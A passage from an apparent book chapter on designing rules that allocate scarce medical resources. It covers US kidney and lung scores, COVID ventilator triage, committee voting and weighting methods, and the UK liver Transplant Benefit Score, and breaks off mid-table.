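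In *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, Friedewald (2013), who chaired the committee, showed the OPTN board what each version would have achieved.

| Version | Projected gain in life-years | Transplants going to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
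| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

The adopted version gave up about two-thirds of the life-years that LYFT was projected to gain. Dropping age matching to meet the legal objection alone accounted for 6,843 of the lost life-years. Few institutions publish the losses from a compromise this clearly, and a board that sees such a table can't later claim it was unaware of them.

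Age did not disappear from the rule. The survival estimate uses age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. By Friedewald's figures, 96.7% of candidates aged 18 to 25 fell in the favoured fifth, but only 10.1% of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody aged 56 or over, although that last group made up 46% of the list. The committee's defence was that age is not the sole determinant and that the four facts together predict survival better than age does. That is a real difference, but a 60-year-old won't notice it, since the effect on them is the same as an age limit. What protects the 60-year-old is that longevity matching covers only the best fifth of kidneys. (Younger patients have made the opposite complaint about Britain's liver formula, as AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* describes.)

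The new rules, which took effect in December 2014, also counted waiting time from a patient's first dialysis rather than from when they joined the list. Some regions and individual commenters opposed this, but the committee kept it because it found that capping this time would disproportionately harm minority candidates, who tend to join the list later. Robinson reports that the racial gap in transplant rates narrowed considerably after the change.

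He calls the result a "messy compromise", and means it mostly as praise. People still argue about it. NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved* (2021) reports that the system prolongs recipients' lives by 8.8 years on average and that other rules could raise this substantially. In *Fixing a Mismatch*, Giorgakis et al. (2025) argue for a return to matching donors and recipients by age.

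The ten years of deliberation also largely overlooked geography. Robinson found hardly any discussion of it in the thousands of pages he read, even though median waiting times differed by more than a factor of two between groups of states. In November 2017, a New York patient who needed a lung sued over similar geographic boundaries, and within days OPTN replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital.

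### Triage scores and disability

In spring 2020, hospitals that expected to run out of ventilators had only weeks to settle a similar argument. White's policy gives priority to the patients with the fewest points. Each patient gets 1 to 4 points based on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which measures how badly the patient's organs are failing. The policy adds 2 points if the patient would probably die within five years even after recovering, or 4 points if they would probably die within one year.

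The extra points can outweigh the chance of surviving the illness. A patient in the best SOFA band who is likely to die of cancer within a year scores 1 + 4 = 5. A patient in the worst SOFA band with no such condition scores 4 and gets the ventilator, though much less likely to leave the hospital alive. White defends counting life-years, arguing that merely maximising the number of survivors is a "thin conception" of the greatest good. He points out that the American rules for allocating lungs also count survival after transplant.

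Disability advocates replied that doctors often underestimate how long disabled people will live, and that even when the estimate is accurate, people who already face a shorter life are further disadvantaged by getting lower priority for care. Some existing plans went further and named particular disabilities as grounds for lower priority. In April 2020 the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services closed a complaint against Pennsylvania after the state removed such criteria from its guidelines.

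White's version of 3 April excludes nobody by category. On the advice of disability experts, he also left out any list of conditions that shorten life, because triage staff might apply it to everyone with a listed condition instead of assessing each person. By 2021 White had changed his mind about using longer-term life expectancy. In *Mitigating Inequities and Saving Lives with ICU Triage during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, he and Bernard Lo rejected it as a criterion and proposed correcting scores for social disadvantage.

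Leaving out the list makes the score depend more on who does the scoring, but even when a hospital agrees on what to count, its staff could still score the same patient differently. Emeruwa (2023), in *Critical Care in a Healthcare Crisis*, tested the University of California's triage policy on intensive care patients in Los Angeles. Although that policy names its conditions, its reliability was relatively poor, meaning that different raters often put the same patient in different priority categories.

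The evidence on race is mixed. Ashana and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, found that SOFA overestimated the risk of death for Black patients, which would move them down a triage list. This is probably partly because SOFA adds points for poor kidney function even when it is stable and long-term, and kidney failure is three to four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans. In Emeruwa's simulations of intensive care bed shortages, neither SOFA scores nor the listed conditions appeared to explain the differences in mortality between racial groups. Both findings can be true, because a score can be wrong for one group without accounting for most of the difference in deaths. But Emeruwa's simulations were based on one health system, and they wouldn't justify using SOFA without checking it locally.

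The choice of format can matter as much as the choice of principle. White lets hospitals either rank patients by their exact totals or sort them into three colour groups, and describes both as reasonable. With colour groups, age breaks ties within a group before the exact total does. A 40-year-old with a total of 3 would go ahead of a 41-year-old with a total of 1, because both are in the red group and White's youngest age band ends at 40. Under exact totals, the 41-year-old would go first. A hospital that picked colours because they're easier to read would give age a much larger role, perhaps without noticing.

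### Averaging the weights

When a committee can't agree on weights, the obvious solution is to average them. Suppose the surgical committee has one slot and three patients, with scores out of 100:

| Patient | Urgency | Time waited | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Q | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| R | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Half the members think only urgency should count, so they rank the patients P, R, Q. The other half think only waiting time should count, so they rank them Q, R, P. Weighting urgency and waiting time equally puts R first, although no member ranks R first.

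There is a good case for choosing R. P and Q each score 100 by one half of the committee's standard and 0 by the other's, whereas R scores 55 by both. A coin toss between P and Q would be worth 50 on average to each half, so if the scores measure how strong each member thinks a patient's claim is, both halves should prefer R to the toss. Averaging also keeps a narrow majority from getting everything. If 54% of the members cared only about urgency, P would win a straight vote, but R would still win under the averaged weights, by 55 points to 54.

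The case against averaging is that the members are making claims about who ought to be treated, not bargaining over shares for themselves. Both halves believe that R is the wrong patient, so if either half is right, averaging picks the wrong patient. The result also depends on arbitrary scales. If an analyst had scored waiting time out of 200, Q would average 100 and R 82.5, and Q would get the slot.

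Averaging people's weights seems reasonable when everyone agrees that both attributes matter and disagrees only about how much. It is a poor way to decide whether an attribute should count at all. If half a committee thinks that using age is unlawful discrimination, giving age half the weight doesn't address their objection.

### Voting, deciding and drawing lots

Members can also vote on cases without agreeing on any weights. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from businesses to organisations that feed people. For each donation, staff had to weigh a shorter journey against greater need.

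Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own views. They compared pairs of possible recipients, and software learned a model from their answers. They could also write a scoring rule themselves, then choose whichever model represented them better. When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks all the possible recipients. The software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives no points for last place, 1 for the next place up, and so on. Participants also chose how much each group's votes should count, and on average they gave staff the most weight. A staff member sees the top recipients on the combined list and makes the final choice.

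Participants felt confident that the models reflected their beliefs. The combined ranking would have distributed past donations more equitably than the staff did, without making journeys less efficient. The charity also learned that its past decisions had been inconsistent. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group at one charity, and misdirecting a food delivery does less harm than misallocating a ventilator.

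Keeping a separate model for each person preserves the difference between a choice that everyone found difficult and one on which two halves of the group were certain and opposed. A pooled model loses that difference. Freedman and colleagues fitted one set of scores to everybody's answers, so two patients who split the vote evenly get nearly equal scores in either case. A committee would want to respond differently to each.

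Under a Borda count, a patient's place in the queue can depend on who else is waiting, which is hard to explain to the person who lost. With P, Q and R, and the two halves of the committee voting as before, all three patients tie. Suppose a patient S, who scores 50 on both attributes, joins the list. Everyone ranks S just below R, so S cannot win, but R now wins outright with 4 points to 3 each for P and Q.

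A third way is to give the decision to an accountable body, as when the kidney committee's proposals went to the OPTN board. Patients, donors and their relatives must hold at least a quarter of that board's seats. Friedewald presented the plan to the board part by part, with the comments on each part and the committee's responses. The committee had dropped fixed antibody limits for certain blood-type matches, as commenters wanted, but left the survival estimate unchanged despite their concerns about using age. A board can weigh the reasons people give, which an average can't do, and it can allow for people changing their minds. Robinson expected public input to work like measurement, but found that participants gradually changed one another's views of what was fair. But a board can be unrepresentative, and people with demanding jobs or illnesses are the least able to attend its hearings.

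A lottery makes sense when the remaining claims are equal, or when nobody can defend preferring one over another. White uses a lottery only after age, occupation and exact score have failed to separate two patients. A hospital could use one sooner, for instance between P and Q, or it could reserve some slots for the most urgent patients and others for those who have waited longest. A lottery used too early ignores priorities that everyone agrees on. For example, nobody on the surgical committee would want a lottery between P and a patient who is less urgent and has waited no longer.

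### Conditions for a fair process

Any of these methods can leave some people sure that the outcome is wrong. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, asked in the late 1990s when such people nevertheless have reason to accept a decision about limited health care. Their answer, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

1. Publicity: the institution publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
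2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can all justify to one another, would accept as relevant.
3. Revision and appeal: people can challenge decisions, and the institution can change them in response to new evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

White's policy meets the third condition only in part. A patient whom the triage team turns down at the outset can appeal only on the grounds that the team made a mistake in the score or the tie-break. That limit is sensible when the team has 90 minutes to decide. An independent committee hears broader appeals against taking a ventilator away, but it too must reject any objection to the framework itself. Since nobody has the job of hearing from patients who think the rule is wrong, a hospital that adopts the policy should add a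 separate, slower route for their complaints.

The main criticism of Daniels and Sabin is that the relevance condition is too weak to settle disagreements. Grawe and the doctors who wanted to maximise life-years all gave reasons that a fair-minded person would accept as relevant, so the condition provides no basis for choosing between their arguments. A committee could therefore satisfy all four conditions and still adopt an unjust rule. It is also unclear who decides who is fair-minded.

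Daniels and Sabin reply that people need a fair process precisely because they share no principle detailed enough to settle these cases. The conditions do rule out some things, such as favours for a surgeon's friends or a tie-break by surname. Published reasons also accumulate like case law, so a committee that gave priority to carers last year has to do so again or explain what has changed. This is a good defence of the process as a source of legitimacy, but it doesn't show that the process leads to the right answer. A hospital that has followed the process can tell patients that their side got a proper hearing, but it should keep checking whether the rule does harm.

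### What to put on record

A programmer, an auditor or a new medical director will eventually ask why the rule is the way it is. For the question of whether urgency can override the one-year limit, the surgical committee's record might read:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | A patient who reaches day 330 gets the next suitable slot. Only a patient likely to die or suffer permanent harm within two weeks goes first. |
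| Reason | The hospital promised that nobody would wait more than a year, and patients plan their lives around it. |
| Owner | The medical director |
| Dissent | Three of nine members would let severe pain override the limit as well. They expect patients in pain to turn up in the emergency department. |
| Review | 1 March, or earlier if more than five patients pass day 365 |

The dissent is worth recording in the dissenters' own terms, preferably as a prediction. If patients in severe pain do start arriving in the emergency department, the committee will know which argument to reopen. If they don't, the three members may change their minds. The review needs a date because nobody has a reason to revisit a rule that seems to be working. The owner should be someone in a permanent post, since the committee may have disbanded by the time a programmer finds a case that its decision doesn't cover.

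## Choosing the form of the rule and its weights

Once the surgical committee has settled its priorities, someone has to choose the kind of rule that will rank the patients. It could be a tiered rule, like the old lung allocation rules, or a composite score, like Stanford's vaccine formula. The hospital could also combine hard constraints with an objective, so that the software searches for the best list that meets every constraint. Or it could use reserved shares, dividing the supply in advance and ranking patients separately for each part.

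The choice looks technical, but in a single week at the invented hospital it decides whether the sickest patient gets an operation.

### Six patients and 300 minutes

The hospital has 300 minutes of theatre time left this week, and six patients are waiting:

| Patient | Urgency (0 to 100) | Weeks waited | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4 | 240 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 120 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 120 |
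| D | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| F | 20 | 10 | 60 |

An analyst who starts from "the sickest first" might write a tiered rule that ranks patients by urgency, breaks ties by waiting time and skips anyone whose operation no longer fits in the time left. Under this rule, patient A is scheduled first and takes 240 minutes. Patients B and C each need more than the remaining 60 minutes, so patient D gets that time.

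Another analyst might read the committee's sentence as a balance between urgency and waiting, and write a composite score:

```
score =  0.6 × urgency
       + 0.4 × (weeks waited ÷ 60 × 100, capped at 100)
```

C scores 69.3, D 64.0, B 62.0 and A 56.7, with E and F far behind. C, D and B fill the 300 minutes.

Someone who takes the one-year promise literally might guarantee a place to anyone past 52 weeks, then treat as many patients as possible and settle ties by total urgency. D gets the guaranteed place. The remaining 240 minutes have room for at most three patients, who must be E, F and either B or C. B is more urgent than C, so B gets in.

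| Rule | Treated | Total urgency | Most urgent patient left out | Longest wait left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered | A, D | 130 | B (70) | C (50 weeks) |
| Composite score | B, C, D | 170 | A (90) | E (20 weeks) |
| Guarantee, then most patients | B, D, E, F | 160 | A (90) | C (50 weeks) |

All three lists use every minute and include D, the only patient who has waited more than a year, so each analyst can claim to have followed the sentence. But two of the lists leave out A, the sickest patient. Even an optimiser that maximised total urgency would leave A out, because B and C together take the same 240 minutes as A and their combined urgency of 130 is higher.

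Details within each rule also affect who is treated. If the tiered rule sorted urgency into bands, with 60 and above as the top band, waiting time would decide between A, B and C, and the theatre would treat B, C and D. If the composite score gave urgency more than about 72% of the weight, it would produce the same list as the tiered rule. For the guarantee, the committee had decided that patients should get the next suitable slot from day 330, not after 52 weeks. C is on day 350, so that threshold would guarantee places to both C and D, and the theatre would treat C, D, E and F.

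### What each form expresses well

A tiered rule suits a priority that nothing else should outweigh, such as treating a patient who would otherwise die this week before one who can safely wait. Its weakness is that later attributes only break ties in earlier ones. Ties are rare on a scale from 0 to 100, so if a committee scores its first priority that way and lists waiting time second, waiting time may almost never affect the order.

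A composite score suits considerations that people are willing to trade against each other. In the formula above, one more week of waiting is worth about 1.1 points of urgency, so C's extra 46 weeks outweigh A's extra 30 points. A score is a poor way to keep a promise such as the one-year limit, because other considerations can outweigh it.

Promises fit better as hard constraints, and an objective can express goals about the whole list, such as the number of patients treated. This week the guarantee doesn't reduce that number, because D's operation is short and D would have been on the list anyway. If D needed 240 minutes, the guarantee would reduce it from three to two. An objective that counts patients also puts A at a disadvantage, because A competes with combinations of shorter operations and could keep losing to them until the guarantee applies, almost a year from now.

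Constraints can be impossible to meet. If three patients are past 52 weeks and each needs 120 minutes, no list can include them all, and the specification has to cover that case. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues describe a standard remedy in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, which is to let the software break the constraints but keep the total violation as small as possible. The designers can weight some violations more heavily than others, but the hospital then still has to choose weights, in this case for breaking its promises.

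A constraint can also keep the members of a shared system from leaving. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, but a rule that treats all patients equally often takes so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that those regions would do better alone. Okada therefore requires every region to gain from taking part, and shows how to come close to the best policy that meets this constraint by adjusting the priority of each class of patient. The model is simplified, but the result suggests that designers can sometimes build a constraint into priority scores instead of enforcing it separately.

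Reserved shares suit commitments to groups whose claims nobody wants to compare directly. The hospital might set aside 120 minutes for the longest waits and 180 for the most urgent patients, although A fits into neither share. If staff fill the waiting share first, D and E get it, and B and F then get the urgent share. If they fill the urgent share first, B and D get it, which leaves the waiting share for C. The order therefore determines whether C is treated, so a policy that gives only the sizes of the shares is incomplete.

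*A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* describes how Germany reserves kidneys from donors aged 65 or over primarily for recipients in the same age group. These recipients are ranked by urgency and waiting time, with preference for nearby patients to keep transport short. The American kidney committee dropped a milder form of age matching on legal advice. In the German simulation, removing the reserve reduced younger adults' disadvantage in waiting time and slightly improved transplant survival overall, but it worsened older patients' access. A simulation can estimate how much the reserve helps older patients and disadvantages younger ones, but it can't determine whether that tradeoff is fair.

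A hospital can also combine these forms. The surgical committee's recorded decision already does, with a guarantee from day 330 and some other ranking for everyone else.

### The American lung score

The allocation of donor lungs in the United States is the largest published example of a move from tiers to a composite score. The old rules had 36 classes and a boundary at 250 nautical miles, and they ranked candidates in a different order for child and adult donors. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes the replacement rules, written for the OPTN board. The board approved them in December 2021, and they took effect on 9 March 2023.

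Each attribute has a rating scale, the function that turns its value into a rating from 0 to 100. The software multiplies the rating by the attribute's weight and adds up the results:

```
score = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 100) over all nine attributes
```

The weights add up to 100, so that is also the highest possible score. These are the weights and scales that the board approved:

| Attribute | Weight | Rating scale |
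|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant, over one year | 25 | A curve that rises faster as the expected time gets shorter |
| Expected survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 | A straight line, with more points for longer survival |
| Blood type | 5 | A steep curve, based on the share of donors whose blood type rules them out |
| Sensitisation | 5 | The same curve, for donors ruled out by antibodies |
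| Height | 5 | The same curve, for donors ruled out by size, calculated separately by type of lung disease |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | All or nothing |
| Previous living donor | 5 | All or nothing |
| Travel efficiency (cost of transport) | 5 | Falls slowly up to 45 nautical miles, steeply up to 90, then slowly |
| Proximity efficiency (other burdens of distance) | 5 | Full points up to 45 nautical miles, a steep fall up to 90, then a gradual decline that steepens after 3,000 |

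The score is calculated to four decimal places, and in the rare event of a tie the candidate who has waited longer goes first.

The two survival scales have different shapes for an ethical reason. The committee wanted to get the most benefit from each organ, so every extra day of survival after a transplant earns the same number of points. For urgency, it wanted to give everyone a fair chance of an offer before it is too late, so a day counts for more when a patient has fewer left. Someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chances by waiting one day, while someone who can wait 100 days loses 1%.

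The curve has a large effect that the weights alone don't show. A candidate expected to live 247 days of the coming year without a transplant gets about 1.9 of the 25 urgency points, while a straight line would give about 8.

The figure of 247 days comes from the sicker of two groups of children under 12. The committee had too few cases to predict survival for each child, so it used group averages. A child in the sicker group gets about 40.5 points: 1.9 for urgency, 18.6 for survival after a transplant and 20 for age. In one of Miller and Alcorn's examples, a candidate gets 18.9 points for urgency. If that candidate is an adult who matches the child on everything else, the adult needs more than 21.6 of the 25 points for survival after a transplant to go first.

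The new system still has some sharp boundaries. A candidate listed the day before turning 18 gets 20 points and keeps them, while one listed a few days later gets none. The committee considered a sliding scale, but decided it first needed evidence linking age to medical need. Another boundary affects candidates who need a kidney or liver as well as lungs. The organ recovery organisation has to offer them the organs together only if their total score is at least 28.

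The table above shows the 2021 design, which may differ from the rules now in force. According to a letter from patient groups published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), OPTN advanced a decision affecting lung candidates in November 2025 despite unanimous opposition from its own lung committee. The groups ask how and when the proposed changes to the score would take effect. The February 2026 agenda of OPTN's executive committee included the implementation of an emergency lung policy (OPTN, 2026).

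### Nominal and effective weight

Survival after a transplant has a weight of 25 and height a weight of 5, which seems to mean that survival matters five times as much. It does so only if candidates differ as widely in survival as in height. Suppose that everyone on a match run scores between 20 and 22 points for survival, while their points for height run from 0 to 5:

| Candidate | Survival (out of 25) | Height (out of 5) | Total |
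|---|---|---|---|
| G | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| H | 20 | 5 | 25 |

H goes first even though G has the best survival score on the list and H has the worst. Survival can separate two of these candidates by at most 2 points, while height can separate them by 5. The 25 is a nominal weight, the number of points available. The effective weight is how far an attribute separates the people on the list.

When the lung committee chose how to measure survival after a transplant, its first simulations counted only the first year. About 90% of candidates would be expected to survive that long, and they would all have got the same score. Survival was worth a quarter of the total score, but it would have made no difference between most pairs of candidates. Counting five years separated them better.

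Other attributes in the lung score also count for less than their weights suggest. Candidates with blood type O, the hardest to match, can accept about half of all donors, so they get less than half of the 5 points for blood type. The 20 points for being under 18 make no difference between two adults. Two candidates expected to live 247 and 325 days differ by only about 1.5 urgency points, and the 10 points for distance can easily outweigh that. The committee wanted that last effect because candidates who can wait should get lungs from nearby and those who can't should get them from further away.

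Effective weights can change without anyone editing the formula. Among the six theatre patients, urgency accounts for a gap of up to 42 points and waiting time for up to 37, so the nominal 60:40 split is in effect about 53:47. If every patient's urgency next week is between 50 and 60, urgency can make a difference of at most 6 points, and the ranking will depend almost entirely on waiting time.

An analyst can check for this by calculating how widely each attribute's points vary across several months of real lists, then showing the committee those figures beside the nominal weights. If an attribute counts for too little, the committee can raise its weight or stretch its rating scale, but stretching the scale also magnifies measurement errors. Given two patients, the five-year survival model correctly predicts which one will live longer only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.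 For this reason, several commenters wanted survival after a transplant to count for less than urgency. The committee kept the two equal because it considered survival after a transplant still worth including and thought the benefit gained from each organ deserved equal weight.

### Choosing the lung weights by simulation

After its second attempt at comparing priorities in pairs, the lung committee put 31% of the weight on age and 6% on distance and efficiency. The policy gave them 20% and 10%, and much of the change was due to simulations.

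The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses transplant data for the US government, has a program that replays past donors and candidates under different rules. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, used it to compare six sets of weights on patients from 2018 and 2019. They varied the weight on distance and the balance between urgency and survival after a transplant:

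| Weight on distance | Waiting list deaths, urgency and survival equal | Waiting list deaths, urgency counted double |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The simulation produced 435 deaths under the old rules, and each of the six versions reduced that number by at least 36%. The number of transplants hardly changed. In the version the committee chose, the median distance between donor and recipient rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles, but slightly fewer lungs had to be flown because more went to patients very close by. Some groups lost priority. People aged 65 or over received 36% of transplants under the old rules and 30% to 33% under the new ones, although fewer of them died waiting.

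The committee chose 10% for distance and equal weights for urgency and survival, which produced 29 more deaths on the waiting list than counting urgency double. Miller and Alcorn justify the equal weights by saying they gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. The overall totals don't obviously support this. The share of recipients who died within two years was only 0.27 percentage points lower than with urgency counted double, or about 14 fewer deaths among some 5,100 transplants. Equal weights might still save more life in the third to fifth years, but the simulation followed recipients for only two. The committee also chose equal weights because most people in the public exercise had considered urgency and survival equally important.

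Six versions cover only a few of the possible mixtures of weights, so Papalexopoulos and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), UNOS and New York University drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. They ran each set through an older version of the simulator 20 times and averaged each of 47 outcomes, such as deaths, distances and differences between blood groups, over those runs. They then fitted a simple formula to predict each outcome from the weights. The formulas accounted for 85% to 99% of the variation in simulations held back from the fitting.

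With these formulas, a computer can find the weights that produce the desired outcomes in seconds. To choose the weight on distance, the researchers looked for the fewest deaths on the waiting list, subject to a limit on the median distance travelled and without widening the gaps in transplant rates between blood types or between heights. Repeating this with different limits gave a curve of deaths against distance. Deaths fell quickly as the weight on distance was reduced from 40%, but below about 10%, each extra mile of travel prevented far fewer deaths.

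For each possible weight given to being under 18, the computer searched for the worst case for children, which was the combination of other weights that gave them the fewest transplants. Even in that case, a weight of about 10% was enough to keep children under 12 at their existing transplant rate, and the rate levelled off at 15% to 20%. UNOS staff had informally suggested 30%, but the committee settled on 20%.

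A committee's time is better spent discussing how far lungs should travel to prevent a death than debating percentages, because patients and surgeons can understand the question. The bend in the curve shows where further travel starts to save fewer lives, but it doesn't settle how far lungs should travel, since a committee that cared only about deaths would go past it.

The results also depend on the accuracy of the simulator, which assumes that transplant centres will accept or refuse offers much as they did before. The MIT team predicted about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list and the SRTR about 40%, though they simulated different patients. Predictions become less reliable as a policy moves further from past practice. Papalexopoulos and colleagues say that the 10% policy avoids this problem because its median distance is close to the old one, but in the SRTR's simulation of more recent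 patients the median rose by 81%. The predictions for blood type turned out to be wrong after launch.

### The unfinished kidney reform

OPTN intended to move kidneys to a composite score as well, but the kidney simulator was so slow that the committee could try only a few policies at a time. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) kept the same simulation model but wrote a new algorithm to run it, which cut the time to simulate one year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. They report results from 50,000 policy simulations. If each covered a single year, running them all on one computer would take about nine days, compared with more than 34 years using the old program. Committee members could explore the results on an interactive website and search for policies themselves. The paper highlights four policies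 that balance the objectives differently.

*Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists ten attributes with a target for each. Some targets are objectives, such as minimising the distance kidneys travel, and others are closer to constraints, such as no loss of access for any blood type. The committee also had to decide how firm its targets were. According to SRTR slides, it would tolerate slightly fewer transplants for very highly sensitised patients if this made access more equal, but would accept no loss for the most sensitised, who are incompatible with at least 99.9% of donors.

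Kidneys vary so much in quality that one set of weights may not suit them all. The committee considered "donor modifiers", which change the weights according to the donor. For the kidneys expected to fail soonest, a modifier could switch off the extra points for children and previous living donors. These patients rarely accept such kidneys, so offering the kidneys to them first wastes time while the kidneys deteriorate.

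The committee's draft rating scale for distance also keeps a boundary from the current rules, under which kidneys go first to candidates within a circle around the donor's hospital. On the draft scale, a candidate keeps 85% of the points at 250 nautical miles but only 25% at 500. Temple describes these two distances as data-driven and already built into the existing circles. Wood (2023), in *Increased Logistical Burden in Circle-based Kidney Allocation*, says policymakers chose the circle sizes ad hoc from a set of plausible options. If Wood is right, the new scale looks data-driven but relies on distances that were originally guesses.

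The committee first aimed to introduce a score with as little disruption as possible, but in September 2023 the OPTN board told it to reduce the number of donated kidneys that go unused or go to patients out of turn, and to consider faster routes for kidneys that are hard to place. The existing simulator could not predict whether a kidney would go unused. By November 2024, the SRTR had a version that could, although it slightly underestimated the number of unused kidneys. None of the versions the SRTR tested could reliably predict how long a kidney would spend in cold storage, which strongly affects whether anyone accepts it.

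OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for 24 November reports that work on the composite score for kidneys was paused in July 2025. Work on faster placement continued separately, and the federal agency that oversees OPTN had asked for revisions to that work. No restart of the composite score project appears to have been announced by October 2026.

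## Choosing what the software measures

Every rule that ranked the six theatre patients started from an urgency score between 20 and 90. Urgency can't be measured directly, so the hospital has to base the score on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. The proxy could be the grade a surgeon ticks on the referral form, the patient's own pain score, or a prediction of how likely the patient is to die or need emergency admission within three months.

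The surgeons who disagreed about what "sickest" means would also disagree about the proxy, since the pain score favours a patient with a worn-out hip and the prediction favours one with a tumour. Careful weighting doesn't help, because a 60% weight on urgency applies to whichever proxy the hospital picked.

An analyst building a prediction also has to decide which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look and whose records to use. In the British scheme for allocating donor livers, these choices moved livers towards older patients, although one of the scheme's aims was to gain more years of life.

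### The Transplant Benefit Score

Until 2018, livers from deceased donors in the UK went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. A working group began looking for an alternative in November 2013, according to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current policy of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ allocation in the UK. NHSBT asked the group for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by how much longer they could expect to live with a particular liver than without a transplant. NHSBT launched the National Liver Offering Scheme on this basis on 20 March 2018.

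When a liver becomes available, the software makes two predictions for each patient on the list and subtracts one from the other. The result is the Transplant Benefit Score:

```
score =  expected days alive in the next five years with this liver
       − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant
```

No score can be higher than 1,826, the number of days in five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. According to AI Snake Oil, the calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, including the patient's age, kidney function and blood sodium.

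The score ranks adults and larger children on the non-urgent list, but only for livers from brain-dead donors. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that NHSBT offered 68% of these livers by score in the first two years. Livers from donors whose circulation had stopped still go to the local centre, which picks the patient.

Some patients need a transplant because of symptoms such as unbearable itching, though they may not be close to death. A score that counts only days alive would presumably rank them very low. NHSBT calls their conditions variant syndromes and puts these patients on a separate list, ranked by waiting time alone. The software randomly sends about one in ten available livers to that list. This is a reserved share, as described in the previous section, and it makes up for the proxy's failure to count symptoms.

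### What the five-year limit leaves out

According to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant's public guide, the scheme aims to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce the number of people who die waiting. A score that stops counting after five years can work against the first aim.

Two invented patients show how. The younger one would live 30 more years with a transplant and 6 without. The older one would live 12 more years with a transplant and 2 without. These are averages, since either patient could die early. The table shows how many of those years fall within different time limits:

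| Years counted | Younger: with, without | Younger: gain | Older: with, without | Older: gain | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5, 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.3, 1.5 | 2.8 | Older |
| 10 | 8.7, 5.2 | 3.5 | 7.7, 1.9 | 5.8 | Older |
| 20 | 16.4, 6.0 | 10.4 | 11.4, 2.0 | 9.4 | Younger |
| All | 30, 6 | 24 | 12, 2 | 10 | Younger |

The older patient gains almost three times as much from a transplant as the younger patient over five years, but the younger patient gains more than twice as much over a lifetime. The younger patient would probably survive most of the next five years even without a transplant, so most of their benefit comes after the period the score covers.

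Doubling the limit to ten years increases the older patient's lead from 1.8 years to 2.3. Without a transplant, the older patient would almost certainly be dead between years five and ten, while the younger one would have a fair chance of being alive. A hospital that plans to raise the limit to be fairer to younger people should therefore calculate the effect before announcing the change.

A patient group warned NHSBT about this problem in 2015, three years before the launch. In comments quoted by AI Snake Oil, the group said the limit "underestimates the gain in life years" and diminishes the benefit for younger patients. It added that children and small adults would keep their priority for small livers, while other young adults would have to compete with everyone else. The designers kept the five-year limit, which they had chosen because data were readily available for that period but not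 for longer follow-up.

Measuring survival over 20 years is difficult because it requires patients who had their transplants at least 20 years ago, when surgery and drugs were different. But the designers could still have roughly estimated survival beyond five years instead of giving those years no value.

There is also an ethical argument for a short horizon. Counting whole lifetimes would give young people a large advantage, which Clive Grawe objected to when the American kidney committee proposed it. Someone who thinks each person has an equal claim to the next few years of life could defend a limit of five years, or even one. NHSBT could have made that argument, but then it should not have described the aim as gaining life-years.

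Another defence is that the younger patient can wait. The older patient might not survive until the next liver, so giving this one to the older patient and the next to the younger may save both. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but for most people the alternative is a transplant later. This defence is good as long as the younger patient gets a liver in time, and the main complaint about the British scheme is that younger patients often don't.

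### Age and the risk of dying while waiting

AI Snake Oil describes at length an investigation of the scheme that the Financial Times published in November 2023. The investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, who found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. She worked out how it applied to her by entering her details in a web app built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

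Researchers later calculated the score for patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. There were 1,808 with complete records who were ill enough to join the waiting list, and the researchers added synthetic data to represent the rest of what the score needs. They measured how ill people were with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a formula based on blood tests. These are the medians for two age groups:

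| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
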